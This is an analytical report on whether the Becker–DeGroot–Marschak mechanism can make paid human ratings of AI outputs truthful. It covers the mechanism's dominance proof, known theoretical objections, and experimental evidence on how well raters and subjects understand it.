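# Whether the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism can make human ratings of AI outputs truthful

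## What raters are paid for and what a truthful rating is

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism is a procedure for finding out what something is worth to a person. She states a reservation price (the most she would pay for it, or the least she would accept to part with it), and a random draw sets the price. She trades at the drawn price if it is at least as good for her as the one she stated, so she does best by stating her true reservation price. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published the mechanism in 1964, and experimental economists still use it.

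Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce, but often cannot tell whether the judgements are right. A payment rule under which raters earned the most by being honest would be valuable to these companies. Whether BDM can supply one depends on exactly what the company is paying raters for.

### The rating task

In this report, a rater is a person whom a company pays to judge AI outputs for training or evaluation. She may pick the better of two answers to the same question, score a single answer on a scale, or mark it correct or incorrect. AI Training Jobs' *Generalist AI Trainer* (2026), a job advertisement, offers $100 an hour to people who will compare answers, rate them for accuracy, helpfulness and tone, and fact-check their claims. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on workers who train AI, describes a more elaborate project in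 which several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps by which such labels shape a language model, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters have judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developer then builds a reward model, a second system that predicts how well any output would score on the criterion, and finally adjusts the language model to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons.

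The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate the process. The model gives each answer a number r and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. If the two numbers are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. If one is a point higher, that answer's chance is about 73%. Training searches for the numbers that best fit the raters' choices. The same formula can rank whole systems instead of single answers. The basic model gives every choice the same weight, whether the rater flipped a coin or spent an hour checking.

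A company doesn't need a rater to tell it whether a program compiles. But no objective test settles whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, a point made in the feature in 凤凰网. Liu and colleagues add two difficulties peculiar to preference ratings. There is typically no true label, because raters may legitimately prefer different things. The finished model's performance also reveals little about any one rater, because it reflects many raters' work, is known only late and is noisy. Checking can also be expensive. A legal memo may contain a definite error, but if an expert needs an afternoon to find it, a company that paid for that check on every memo would have no use for the first rater.

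An output is unverifiable here if the payer cannot establish whether it is correct by the time the rater is paid. This includes a forecast that will prove right or wrong next year. Coyne discusses two checks that companies run. They compare ratings with "gold" labels that the designers wrote themselves, and they measure how often raters agree with one another. But gold labels exist only where somebody has already done the work, and raters can agree on a wrong answer.

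### Truthful reports and three kinds of failure

A truthful rating reports what the rater believes after examining the output, even if that belief is wrong. What the belief is about depends on the question. Coyne's main distinction is among three roles that raters may have: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about a fact or about community opinion, or exercising some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Suppose a rater finds a joke harmless but knows that company policy forbids it. Marking a violation would be truthful if the question is about policy, but not if it is about harm. The question must therefore specify what raters are judging before a payment scheme can reward truthful answers. The simplest question, used in the numerical example below, is whether an output is correct.

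A rating can be wrong because the rater did not examine the item. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater treats an item carefully with some probability and otherwise picks either answer with probability one half. A rater can also have AI do the work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that people whom OpenAI paid to rate outputs had cheated with AI. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their working conditions, and both can only make raters more tempted to skip examining the item.

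A rater may also check the output and misreport what she finds. She might notice the invented citation but write "fine" because flagging it would require a paragraph of explanation, or because her bonus depends on matching another rater who will probably write "fine". *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that raters may answer strategically if they believe certain patterns of answers bring them better outcomes.

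The remaining failure is honest error, in which an evaluator truthfully reports a mistaken belief. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes they believed the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. The paper allows for two sources of such mistakes. The evaluator may see only part of what happened, or she may see everything but lack the competence to judge it, as with an attempted proof she cannot follow.

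Payment can act directly on not looking and on misreporting, because both are choices. The rater knows whether she looked and what she saw, and she may well act differently if the money favours it. Honest error isn't a choice, and no bonus will make her report a flaw that she has not noticed. Money gets at it only by inducing more care: with more to gain from being right, she may open the cited source or work the sum again, and so arrive at a better belief. Where extra care would reveal nothing, as in a second viewing of the same video from the same angle, extra money buys nothing either. (A higher wage might attract abler raters, but that is recruitment, and it leaves the rater already at the screen as fallible as before.)

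### Four terms

A rater who would check one more answer for $2 but not for $1.99 has a reservation price of $2.

A payment rule is incentive compatible if the reporter does best by reporting truthfully. Suppose an answer key will come out tomorrow and the rater earns $1 if her label matches it. She does best by choosing the label she thinks is more likely to be right, so the rule is incentive compatible for labels.

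A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever anyone else does. The rater who is scored against the answer key has one, because what other raters write doesn't affect her pay.

A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is best given that player's own information and the others' strategies. If two raters earn a bonus only when their labels match, writing "fine" on everything is an equilibrium because neither gains by changing strategy alone, but the resulting labels are useless to the payer. Saying that a scheme makes honesty an equilibrium is therefore a weaker claim than saying it makes honesty dominant. In an equilibrium, honesty need only be best when the others are honest too, and there may be other equilibria in which nobody is honest.

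### How much judgement ratings contain

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs that raters have no settled judgement to report in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt at different times and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the cases show that such ratings occur, but not that they are common. PluriHarms gives a better idea of frequency. Its 100 raters scored the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

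The paper's finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts comes from PluriHarms alone. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they measured how much her scores varied and divided that by the variation expected if the same number of prompts were picked at random from all those she had rated. A ratio near 1 means that her scores within a theme were as scattered as her scores in general. They then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. Verdicts from the more consistent half often differed from those of the whole pool. They also leaned toward harmful, because the more consistent raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the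 others.

The figure needs some caution because part of the flipping comes simply from changing the pool. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half counted, but 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. A theme can also contain both mild and grave prompts, so a rater who carefully tells them apart will score as inconsistent. Even so, the majority label from five raters seems to depend a good deal on which five are chosen. Carelessness doesn't explain all the inconsistency, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

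In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how often people approve wrong AI answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each problem. Four answers were right and four wrong, and the researchers chose problems that most participants could not solve themselves. Participants earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct verdict. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, little better than guessing. Those who also saw an explanation supporting the answer accepted 58.0% of the wrong ones, and those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 46.9%. Each of these rates for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, too few to be sure of the ranking. It is more certain that people in every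 group approved roughly half of the wrong answers, even though they were paid for correct verdicts.

Expertise does not obviously solve this problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI assessments of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs.

Two experiments give some evidence on whether payment makes people more careful. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. In one of the three experiments, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice in 42.3% of cases,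 compared with 20.0% in the control group. That is a large gain, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the money and how much from the feedback, and someone paying for ratings of unverifiable outputs can't give such feedback. Participants were also solving problems with help, which is not quite the same as rating. In another experiment, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants could ask a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people without AI scored 27%.

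### A running example

One set of numbers will serve for the rest of the discussion. Of the AI outputs that a company wants rated, 80% are correct. A rater who examines an output receives a signal, meaning whatever she learns by looking, and here it takes one of two values: the output seems "fine" or it seems "flawed". She sees "fine" for 90% of correct outputs and for 40% of flawed ones. In a typical batch of 100:

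| | Seems "fine" | Seems "flawed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Flawed outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Before looking, she believes that any given output is correct with probability 0.8. Of the 80 that seem fine, 72 are correct, so after seeing "fine" her belief rises to 72/80 = 0.9. Of the 20 that seem flawed, 8 are correct after all, so after seeing a flaw it drops to 8/20 = 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table:

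P(correct, given "flawed") = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

The probability that the output is correct is as high as 0.4, even though she has just spotted a flaw, because correct outputs are four times as common as flawed ones. False alarms therefore make up a large share of all alarms, even though only 10% of correct outputs trigger one. Her truthful report is "0.4" if the company asks for a probability, and "flawed" if it asks for the more likely verdict.

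This rater is more accurate than some who have been measured. The experts in *EduPanel* had the same false alarm rate but caught only 44% of errors, compared with 60% here. Participants who saw bare answers in the study by Palod and colleagues would do far worse. If their acceptance rates held for a batch that was 80% correct, an approval would raise the probability that an output is correct only to about 0.82, and a rejection would lower it only to about 0.78.

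A rater who looks at all 100 outputs and labels them honestly gets 84 right. She catches 12 of the 20 flawed outputs, misses the other 8, and wrongly flags 8 good ones. All 16 mistakes are honest errors, and if more care let her catch four more flaws, she would make only 12. A rater who looks but writes "fine" whenever a flag would be troublesome withholds some of the 12 catches the company is paying for. A rater who never looks and writes "fine" on everything still gets 80 right, only four fewer than the careful rater, but her labels contain no information about which outputs are flawed.

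## Running a BDM elicitation and why honesty pays

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described their mechanism in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, published in *Behavioral Science* in 1964. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe had tried something similar in 1797, according to *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* (Berry, Fischer and Guiteras, 2012). He wanted to learn what his poem *Hermann and Dorothea* was worth to the publisher Friedrich Vieweg, so he sealed a price in an envelope and invited Vieweg to bid against it. Goethe's lawyer then revealed the price to Vieweg, so Goethe could learn nothing from the bid.

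### The procedure

In the buying form, someone bids for an item before anybody knows its price. Suppose the item is a mug worth $4 to her, meaning she would buy it at any price below $4 and refuse at any price above. The experimenter tells her that a random draw will set the price between $0 and $10, with every price equally likely. She states the most she would pay, and then the experimenter draws the price. If it is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at the drawn price; otherwise, she keeps her money. If she bids $4 and the draw is $2.50, she pays $2.50 for a mug worth $4 to her, a gain of $1.50.

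BDM can also be used for selling. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture slides on the theory of experiments, describes an owner who states the least she would accept for an item. The experimenter then draws an offer. She keeps the item if the offer is below her figure and otherwise sells at the offer. People can sell work in the same way. Suppose a rater would check one more answer for no less than $2. She states $2, and the company draws a fee between $0 and $5. If the fee is $3.10, she checks the answer and earns $3.10. If it is $1.40, she does no work and gets no pay.

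A take-it-or-leave-it offer is simpler but yields less information. Berry and colleagues point out that someone who accepts an offer at $2 might have been willing to pay $2.01 or $20.

### Why the honest bid is best

The bidder's value is v, her bid is b and the drawn price is p. She gains v − p if she buys and nothing if she doesn't.

Suppose first that she bids b, which is above her value v. If the price is v or less, she buys at that price whether she bids b or v. If the price is above b, she doesn't buy with either bid. The bids lead to different results only when the price is above v but no higher than b. She would not have bought with an honest bid, but with the high bid she must pay more than the item is worth to her. If she bids $5 for the $4 mug and the price drawn is $4.60, she loses 60 cents.

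Now suppose she bids below her value. This again makes no difference if the price is at most b or above v, but at a price between the two she misses a purchase she would have liked. If she bids $3 and the price drawn is $3.20, she forgoes a gain of 80 cents.

So a false bid never does better than the true one, and at some prices it does worse. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and the buyer doesn't need to guess which prices are likely. Her bid determines only whether she buys, while the draw determines what she pays. If she had to pay her own bid, she would have reason to bid less than $4, since buying at $4 would leave her no better off. The same reasoning applies to a rater selling her work. If she would accept $2 but asks for $3, hoping for a higher fee, and the company draws $2.50, she loses a job that would have left her 50 cents better off.

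### The same offer as a list of choices

Experimenters often find BDM hard to explain, and Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends a version without bids or prices. The subject sees a list of 2,000 questions. The first offers a cheeseburger or $0.01, the second a cheeseburger or $0.02, and so on up to $20.00. She chooses one option for every question. The experimenter then draws one question at random and gives her what she chose. She has no reason to lie on any question, because if that question is drawn, she would get the option she likes less.

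Answering 2,000 questions about a cheeseburger would be tedious, so the participant names only the amount at which she would switch from the burger to the money, and the experimenter fills in the rest. That switch point is her reservation price, and the amount on the drawn row serves as the random price. Unlike in the selling form, she doesn't own the burger at the start. Healy suggests that this presumably avoids the endowment effect, the tendency of people to ask more for something they already own than they would have paid to get it.

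### What a wrong bid costs

The dominance argument shows that a wrong bid can't help the bidder, but it doesn't show how large the loss from a wrong bid is, and that loss is very small.

Let the price be uniform between 0 and R, so that a narrow band of prices of width dp comes up with probability dp/R. Someone who bids b buys at every price up to b and gains v − p each time. Her expected gain is

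G(b) = ∫₀ᵇ (v − p)/R dp = (vb − b²/2)/R.

An honest bid gives G(v) = v²/(2R). The difference between the two is the expected cost of misreporting:

G(v) − G(b) = (b − v)²/(2R).

For the mug, R = $10 and v = $4, so an honest bid earns 80 cents on average. A bid of $5 earns 75 cents. The overbid matters only when the price lands between $4 and $5, which happens one time in ten, and the bidder then overpays by 50 cents on average, so the expected loss is five cents. This loss grows with the square of the error, so a bid of $6 lowers the average gain by 20 cents, and a bid of $8 lowers it by 80 cents, to zero.

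A bidder who would need a minute's thought to decide whether the mug is worth $4 or $5 to her can therefore expect to gain only about five cents from thinking about it, and many people will sensibly not bother. *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism* (Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher, 2013) found that 62% of bids fell on multiples of $5 in an experiment with prices up to $50.

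Rounding of this kind mostly adds noise in both directions. A small side motive does more damage because it pushes every bid the same way. Suppose each dollar she adds to her bid gives her ten cents' worth of satisfaction at seeming generous. She then does best to overbid by 0.10 × R, which here is $1, or a quarter of her true value.

The experimenter can make errors more expensive by narrowing the price range. Halving it to $5 doubles the cost of the $5 bid to ten cents, but the range must still cover everything the mug might be worth to anyone. Healy mentions another option, drawing the rows near people's likely switch points more often, but this makes the instructions harder to follow. Changing the range may also shift bids, although in theory it should not. *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2025) describes the evidence for such shifts as overwhelming. Experimenters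 often save money by paying out on only one of many bids, but this makes errors less expensive. An experimenter who collects a hundred bids from each person and pays out on one divides the expected cost of each error by a hundred, so the five cents become a twentieth of a cent.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumed that the bidder knows v. If she doesn't, she may look for hints in the procedure. She might infer from a range of high prices that the mug is good, and her bid would then partly reflect the experimenter's choice of range.

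The proof also assumed that her bid doesn't affect the price, and this must hold for later prices as well as today's. Berry and colleagues offered a water filter to 1,265 villagers, who accepted plain offers more often than the BDM bids predicted. One explanation the researchers tested was that bidders bid low to keep the filter's future price down. The results were inconclusive, but the worry is reasonable wherever buyer and seller will meet again.

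The bidder shouldn't know the price in advance either, though for a different reason. Once Vieweg had heard Goethe's price, bidding honestly still couldn't hurt him, but he no longer had a reason to state his real limit. If he was willing to pay Goethe's price, any bid at or above it would have bought the poem on the same terms. For the same reason, every row in the list version must have some chance of being the one that counts.

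The dominance argument also requires the bidder to believe that the sale will take place. If she suspects that no mug will change hands, a bid of $4 and a bid of $9 both cost her nothing, so she has no reason to bid her true value.

The last condition, monotonicity, concerns how she chooses between gambles. One gamble dominates another if its result is at least as good for every draw and better for at least one. Someone with monotonic preferences never chooses a dominated gamble. Healy illustrates this with six questions and a die roll that determines which one pays. A person who lies on the third question gets the same result as an honest person if the die shows 1, 2, 4, 5 or 6, but gets the option she likes less if it shows 3, so by lying she chooses a dominated gamble.

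In *Incentives in Experiments*, Healy, Azrieli and Chambers built a general theorem on this idea. They model an experiment as a list of decisions, with a payment rule that determines what a person receives from the choices she announces, usually through a random draw. The rule is incentive compatible if announcing her true favourite in every decision gives her the best gamble available. Without some assumption about how people rank such gambles, no rule can guarantee this for an experiment with more than one decision. If people are monotonic, paying for one randomly chosen decision guarantees it. This is also essentially the only rule that does, apart from variants such as adding a chance of a fixed $10 that doesn't depend on the answers. The result applies to BDM because the cheeseburger list is an experiment of this kind, with 2,000 decisions of which one pays.

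Paying for all the decisions requires another assumption, that a person prefers getting her favourite option from every decision to any other bundle. This assumption fails whenever the decisions interact. If she received her choice on every row of Healy's list, she could end up with several hundred cheeseburgers, and that prospect would affect her choices well before the switch point.

Monotonicity seems like a weak assumption. It doesn't require the bidder to be indifferent to risk or, on its own, to follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble by weighting each outcome's utility by its probability. But problems arise when the item she is pricing is itself a gamble.

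### Karni and Safra's objection: pricing a lottery

Psychologists and economists in the 1970s found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Some of the experiments used BDM to collect the prices. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that people with consistent preferences could produce this pattern. They proved that BDM reveals a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person likes as much as the lottery, if and only if her preferences fit expected utility theory.

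An example that Healy takes from Charles Holt and others shows how answering honestly can stop being a person's best choice. Let L be a lottery that gives $3 or nothing with equal chances. The list has two rows, one offering L or $1 and the other L or $2, and a coin flip decides which row pays. Suppose a cautious person gives a 25% chance a weight of 0.15, a 50% chance a weight of 0.4 and a 75% chance a weight of 0.6 (illustrative weights). She values a gamble by starting with the amount she is sure to get, then adding each further step up in money multiplied by her weight for the chance of reaching it. On its own, L is worth $3 × 0.4 = $1.20 to her, so her honest answers are L on the first row and $2 on the second.

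Before the coin falls, her honest answers give her a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3. She values this at $2 × 0.6 + $1 × 0.15 = $1.35. If she lies on the first row and takes the $1, she has an equal chance of getting $1 or $2, which she values at $1 + $1 × 0.4 = $1.40. So she lies, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that L is worth less than $1 to her. Someone who used the plain probabilities as weights would tell the truth, because they would value the honest answers at $1.75 and the lie at $1.50.

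Lying benefits her only because she multiplies the coin and the lottery together into a single gamble over final prizes, a step economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. If she instead takes one row at a time and values L at $1.20, honesty gives her $1.20 or $2, depending on the coin, while lying gives her $1 or $2, so honesty is the better choice. Paying for one random decision stays truthful under several theories that depart from expected utility but have people evaluate each row separately, including the original 1979 version of prospect theory. Many later economists thought Karni and Safra had shown that it works only under expected utility, but Karni and Safra had assumed reduction without saying so, as Healy points out. Their bidder violates monotonicity because she combines reduction with distorted weights, and anyone who does both will choose a dominated gamble in some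 cases.

It is harder to say whether many real people are like her. In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy that Healy describes, participants priced a $2 bet on each of three urns. One held five red and five black balls, and a lottery had decided the contents of the other two. Anyone who reduces compound lotteries should price all three bets the same, but only 17% of participants did. That is reassuring for BDM, but Halevy collected the prices with BDM, so using this result to defend the mechanism assumes that it elicited truthful prices.

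Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, tested payment for one random decision more directly. Their 1,003 participants answered a series of questions, knowing that one of the questions might determine their pay, and later answered one of them again. For some participants, the repeated answer alone determined their pay. If random payment didn't affect answers, the two sets of answers should have had the same distribution, but they differed for two of the four questions tested this way. One was a choice between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7. The earlier studies that Calford and Chakraborty review had mixed results. This evidence is a reason to check monotonicity when the options are gambles, even though it seems like common sense, but it doesn't show that BDM bids are worthless.

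### Horowitz's objection: pricing an ordinary good

Horowitz (2006) argues in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible* that truthful bidding can fail to be optimal even for a mug, which involves no chance. The bidder doesn't know whether she will get the mug or what she will pay, and she may care about that uncertainty. Suppose that going home without the mug would feel as bad as losing $1, but only if she had expected to get it. When most of the possible prices are low, she expects to get the mug and should bid up to $5 to avoid the disappointment. When most are high, she should bid $4. Her best bid therefore depends on the distribution of prices, which should be irrelevant according to the dominance proof.

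Horowitz drops the assumption that the bidder has a fixed value v, meaning that the mug is worth the same to her inside the procedure as it would be in a shop. Monotonicity then fails too, because her ranking of "mug for $4.50" against "no mug" changes with the rest of the gamble. Karni and Safra's bidder, by contrast, has a stable price for L but misstates it.

Tymula and colleagues tested whether bids move with the price distribution even among people who understand the rules. Only volunteers who answered every comprehension question correctly could take part. The 27 participants bid on a backpack, an iPod and a pair of headphones, over an average of 140 rounds. In each round they learned that one price had a 51% chance of being drawn and each of the others had a 1% chance. When the likely price was within about $3 of a person's average bid for the item, a $1 increase in that price raised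 the person's bid by 41 cents. Practice didn't weaken this effect. Over the full range of likely prices, the effect was only 9 cents per dollar.

The researchers conclude that misunderstanding is an unlikely cause and that the bids reveal something about preferences. The cost formula gives reason for some caution, because only one of the 140 rounds counted for payment. Someone with a value of $20 who raised her bid to $22 because that was a likely price would lose about $1.03 on average if that round counted, but with a 1 in 140 chance of it counting, her expected loss is less than a cent. With so little at stake, we can't tell whether a bid reflects a real taste for winning or the influence of a number that happened to be on the screen. In either case, anyone who uses the bids has to allow for the possibility that the distribution of prices affected them.

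### A checklist for ratings

A company that wants to use BDM in paying raters would need all of the following to hold.

1. The rater knows her value when she bids. If she is pricing the work of checking an answer, she needs a fair idea of how long it will take. If she is pricing something that depends on whether the answer is correct, she needs to have looked at it first, and looking costs her effort.
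2. Her bid doesn't affect any price she will face. The company has to draw the fee at random, keep it hidden until she has bid, and refrain from using this month's bids to set next month's rates. A rater who suspects otherwise has every reason to ask for more than she would accept.
3. The company can carry out the trade. Paying a fee for completed work is easy enough. A promise of $1 if the output is correct is worthless as an incentive unless somebody establishes whether it is correct and the rater can trust the verdict. Healy knows of no strictly incentive compatible way to elicit beliefs about events that nobody can observe and verify, and adds, "I imagine it's impossible."
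4. An honest bid is worth the trouble. Raters judge many outputs for small sums, so the expected cost of a careless bid may well be a fraction of a cent, less than the value of the seconds it saves.
5. She never picks a dominated gamble. A promise that pays only if an output is correct is a lottery, so Karni and Safra's objection applies to it in full. Even a rater with impeccable preferences can avoid a dominated gamble only if she recognises it as one, which means that she has to understand the offer.

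## Testing whether raters understand the offer

Economists test whether people understand BDM by having them price something with a known cash value, such as a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2. The card is worth $2 to everyone, so an owner who understands why it is best to state their true value asks for $2, and an asking price far from $2 is a mistake. In most experiments that have used this test, most people got it wrong.

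### The two-dollar card

*Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (Cason and Plott, 2012; journal version 2014) reports an experiment in which students in introductory classes were each given a paper card. *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2020) describes the set-up. Each student wrote on the front of the card the price at which she would sell it back, then turned it over and removed a strip of tape that hid a random price. The usual BDM rule decided whether she sold, and if she didn't, she exchanged the card for $2. Only 16.7% of the students made an offer within five cents of $2.

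The wrong offers formed a pattern, and Cason and Plott concluded that some students had mistaken the procedure for a first-price auction, in which the lowest offer wins and the seller receives the price she named. Some students' statements about what they should be paid were consistent with this explanation. A seller who makes this mistake has good reason to ask for more than $2, because she gains nothing by selling a $2 card for $2. Cason and Plott call the mistake a game form misconception and warn that someone who didn't know the card's value could easily take the resulting offers for an unusual preference. A company could make the same error with its raters and read high asks as a sign that the work is unpleasant.

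The size of the mark-up follows from a short calculation. Let the card be worth v and let the price be uniform between 0 and R. A seller who asks b, and thinks she will receive b whenever the price is at least that high, expects

v × b/R + b × (1 − b/R),

which is largest at b = (v + R)/2, halfway between the card's value and the top of the range. In Drichoutis and Nayga's own experiment, with a €5 card and prices up to €8, the best ask is €5 under BDM and €6.50 under first-price rules. A buyer who makes this mistake errs in the other direction. If she thinks she will pay her own bid, she does best to bid half her value, so she would bid $2 for the $4 mug.

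### Doubts about the diagnosis

*Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the pricing errors but did not support the explanation that people mistake BDM for a first-price auction. If that were the cause, people should price well in a real first-price auction. Across four treatments, however, the misconception that fitted the BDM data could not also account for choices in closely related tasks. Participants who saw the two tasks side by side treated them as the same, even when warned that they differed.

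This result is evidence against the idea that people misread the price rule but choose well under the rule they imagine. Some of them may still misread the rule and also choose poorly under the one they imagine.

Drichoutis and Nayga found no sign of the first-price misconception. They had 269 students in Athens price the €5 card, some under BDM and some under first-price rules, while remembering either one letter or six. With six letters to remember, students' BDM asks were further from €5, and random choice explained them better than first-price reasoning did. Students who scored high on a reasoning test were largely unaffected, and so were asks in the first-price auction, whose payment rule is easier to follow. Rating work can also strain memory. A rater who has just read a long legal memo and must now price the job of checking it may have little attention left for the payment rule.

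### What changes the errors

Changing how people are paid seems to do little to make their asks more accurate. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, ran three experiments with more than 3,800 people in all. In the BDM experiment, they varied whether one decision counted or all of them, and whether payment was certain, possible or hypothetical. None of this affected how far asks were from the card's value. Asks were more accurate when the card was worth more and when the range of prices was narrower. They were also more accurate in a second-price auction, where a rival's offer, rather than a random draw, sets the price.

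The researchers doubt that misunderstanding caused the errors, because they had screened strictly for attention and comprehension. But a person who knows the rules can pass such a screen without realizing that no other asking price can do better than the honest one.

*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used BDM with AI-written text. Participants rated models' outputs and then bid from a $15 allowance for premium access to the model they preferred. The researchers explained the mechanism but did not carry out the purchases. If Drichoutis and colleagues are right, that may not have made the bids any worse, but real purchases would not have made them accurate either.

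The range of possible prices has a large effect on how much people ask for. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) reports results from an earlier experiment in which people priced a $3 card under three ranges. The average ask was $2.68 with prices up to $4, $3.41 with prices up to $6, and $5.45 with the widest range. This may be partly because a wider range lowers the expected loss from a given error.

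First-price thinking can't explain all of these errors, because a seller who expects to receive her own ask would never ask less than $3 for a $3 card. A pull towards the middle of the range can explain both the asks that are too low when the middle is $2 and those that are too high when the range is wide. But it predicts no error when the range runs to $6 and the card's value is exactly in the middle, yet the average ask in that case was 41 cents too high. Sellers probably made more than one kind of mistake.

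Drichoutis, Horlick and Palma (2026) registered a follow-up trial, *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, that could separate the two explanations. Seventy-five people were to state asking prices for cards worth $3, $6 and $9, with the drawn price always between $0 and $12. The researchers predict that people will ask too much for the $3 card, about the right amount for the $6 card and too little for the $9 card. First-price thinking would instead raise all three asking prices. Data collection was planned for late February, but the registry entry contains no results.

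Telling people to be honest is not a complete remedy. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, a book chapter, reports that experimenters often tell participants that stating their true price is in their interest, yet the top of the price range still tends to influence what sellers ask.

*Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field* is an exception to these poor results. Burchardi, De Quidt and colleagues found that 86% of participants in rural Uganda bid optimally for an item of known value, and that comprehension was very high. So ordinary people can understand BDM. University students did far worse on the whole, which suggests that how experimenters explain and run the procedure matters a great deal.

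### Whether BDM at least gets the order right

A company that uses ratings to rank outputs could still use asks that are all 20% too high, because the order would be the same. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, tested whether BDM gets the order right even when the amounts are wrong. In a laboratory in Potsdam, 75 people could sell a virtual object worth 60 cents and another 75 could sell one worth 30 cents, with prices between 0 and 100 cents. The instructions were minimal, with no examples. Only 13.3% of the first group and 5.3% of the second gave a payoff-maximising ask, but the average ask was higher for the more valuable object, at 73 cents compared with 54 cents.

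The common answers fit a mixture of mistakes. The most common ask for the 60-cent object was 80 cents, which is what someone using first-price reasoning would choose. For the 30-cent object, that reasoning leads to an ask of 65 cents, but the most common asks were 50 and 60. People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to give the best ask, which Späth takes as a sign that misunderstanding partly caused the mistakes.

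Späth concludes that BDM suits studies that compare the values of several goods, even with minimal instructions. This conclusion needs some qualification for ratings, because each participant saw only one object. The experiment therefore compared groups and did not test whether any one person would put her own items in the right order. One object was also worth twice as much as the other, and 75 people priced each, which made the difference easier to detect.

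Individual asks overlapped a good deal. The standard deviations were 17.5 and 15.1 cents, so if asks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen owner of the 60-cent object would ask less than a randomly chosen owner of the 30-cent object about one time in five. With five people pricing each object, the averages would be in the wrong order only about 3% of the time. If the objects' values had differed by 10 cents instead of 30, and the gap between asks had shrunk in proportion, that figure would be about 27%. Two competent AI answers to the same question may well be closer in value than Späth's two objects, and few companies will pay 75 people to price each answer.

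### One list or separate questions

The list version of BDM is easier to explain, but it can distort people's choices. In *Separated decisions*, Brown and Healy (2018) found that paying for one randomly selected row distorted choices when participants saw all the rows in one list. The distortion disappeared when the researchers shuffled the rows and showed each on a separate screen.

Seeing the other choices in a list seems to be enough to change an answer, so the random draw may not be the cause. Drichoutis and colleagues describe work by Freeman and Mayraz, who found that people took more risks when a choice was part of a list than when it stood alone, even if they knew beforehand which choice would count.

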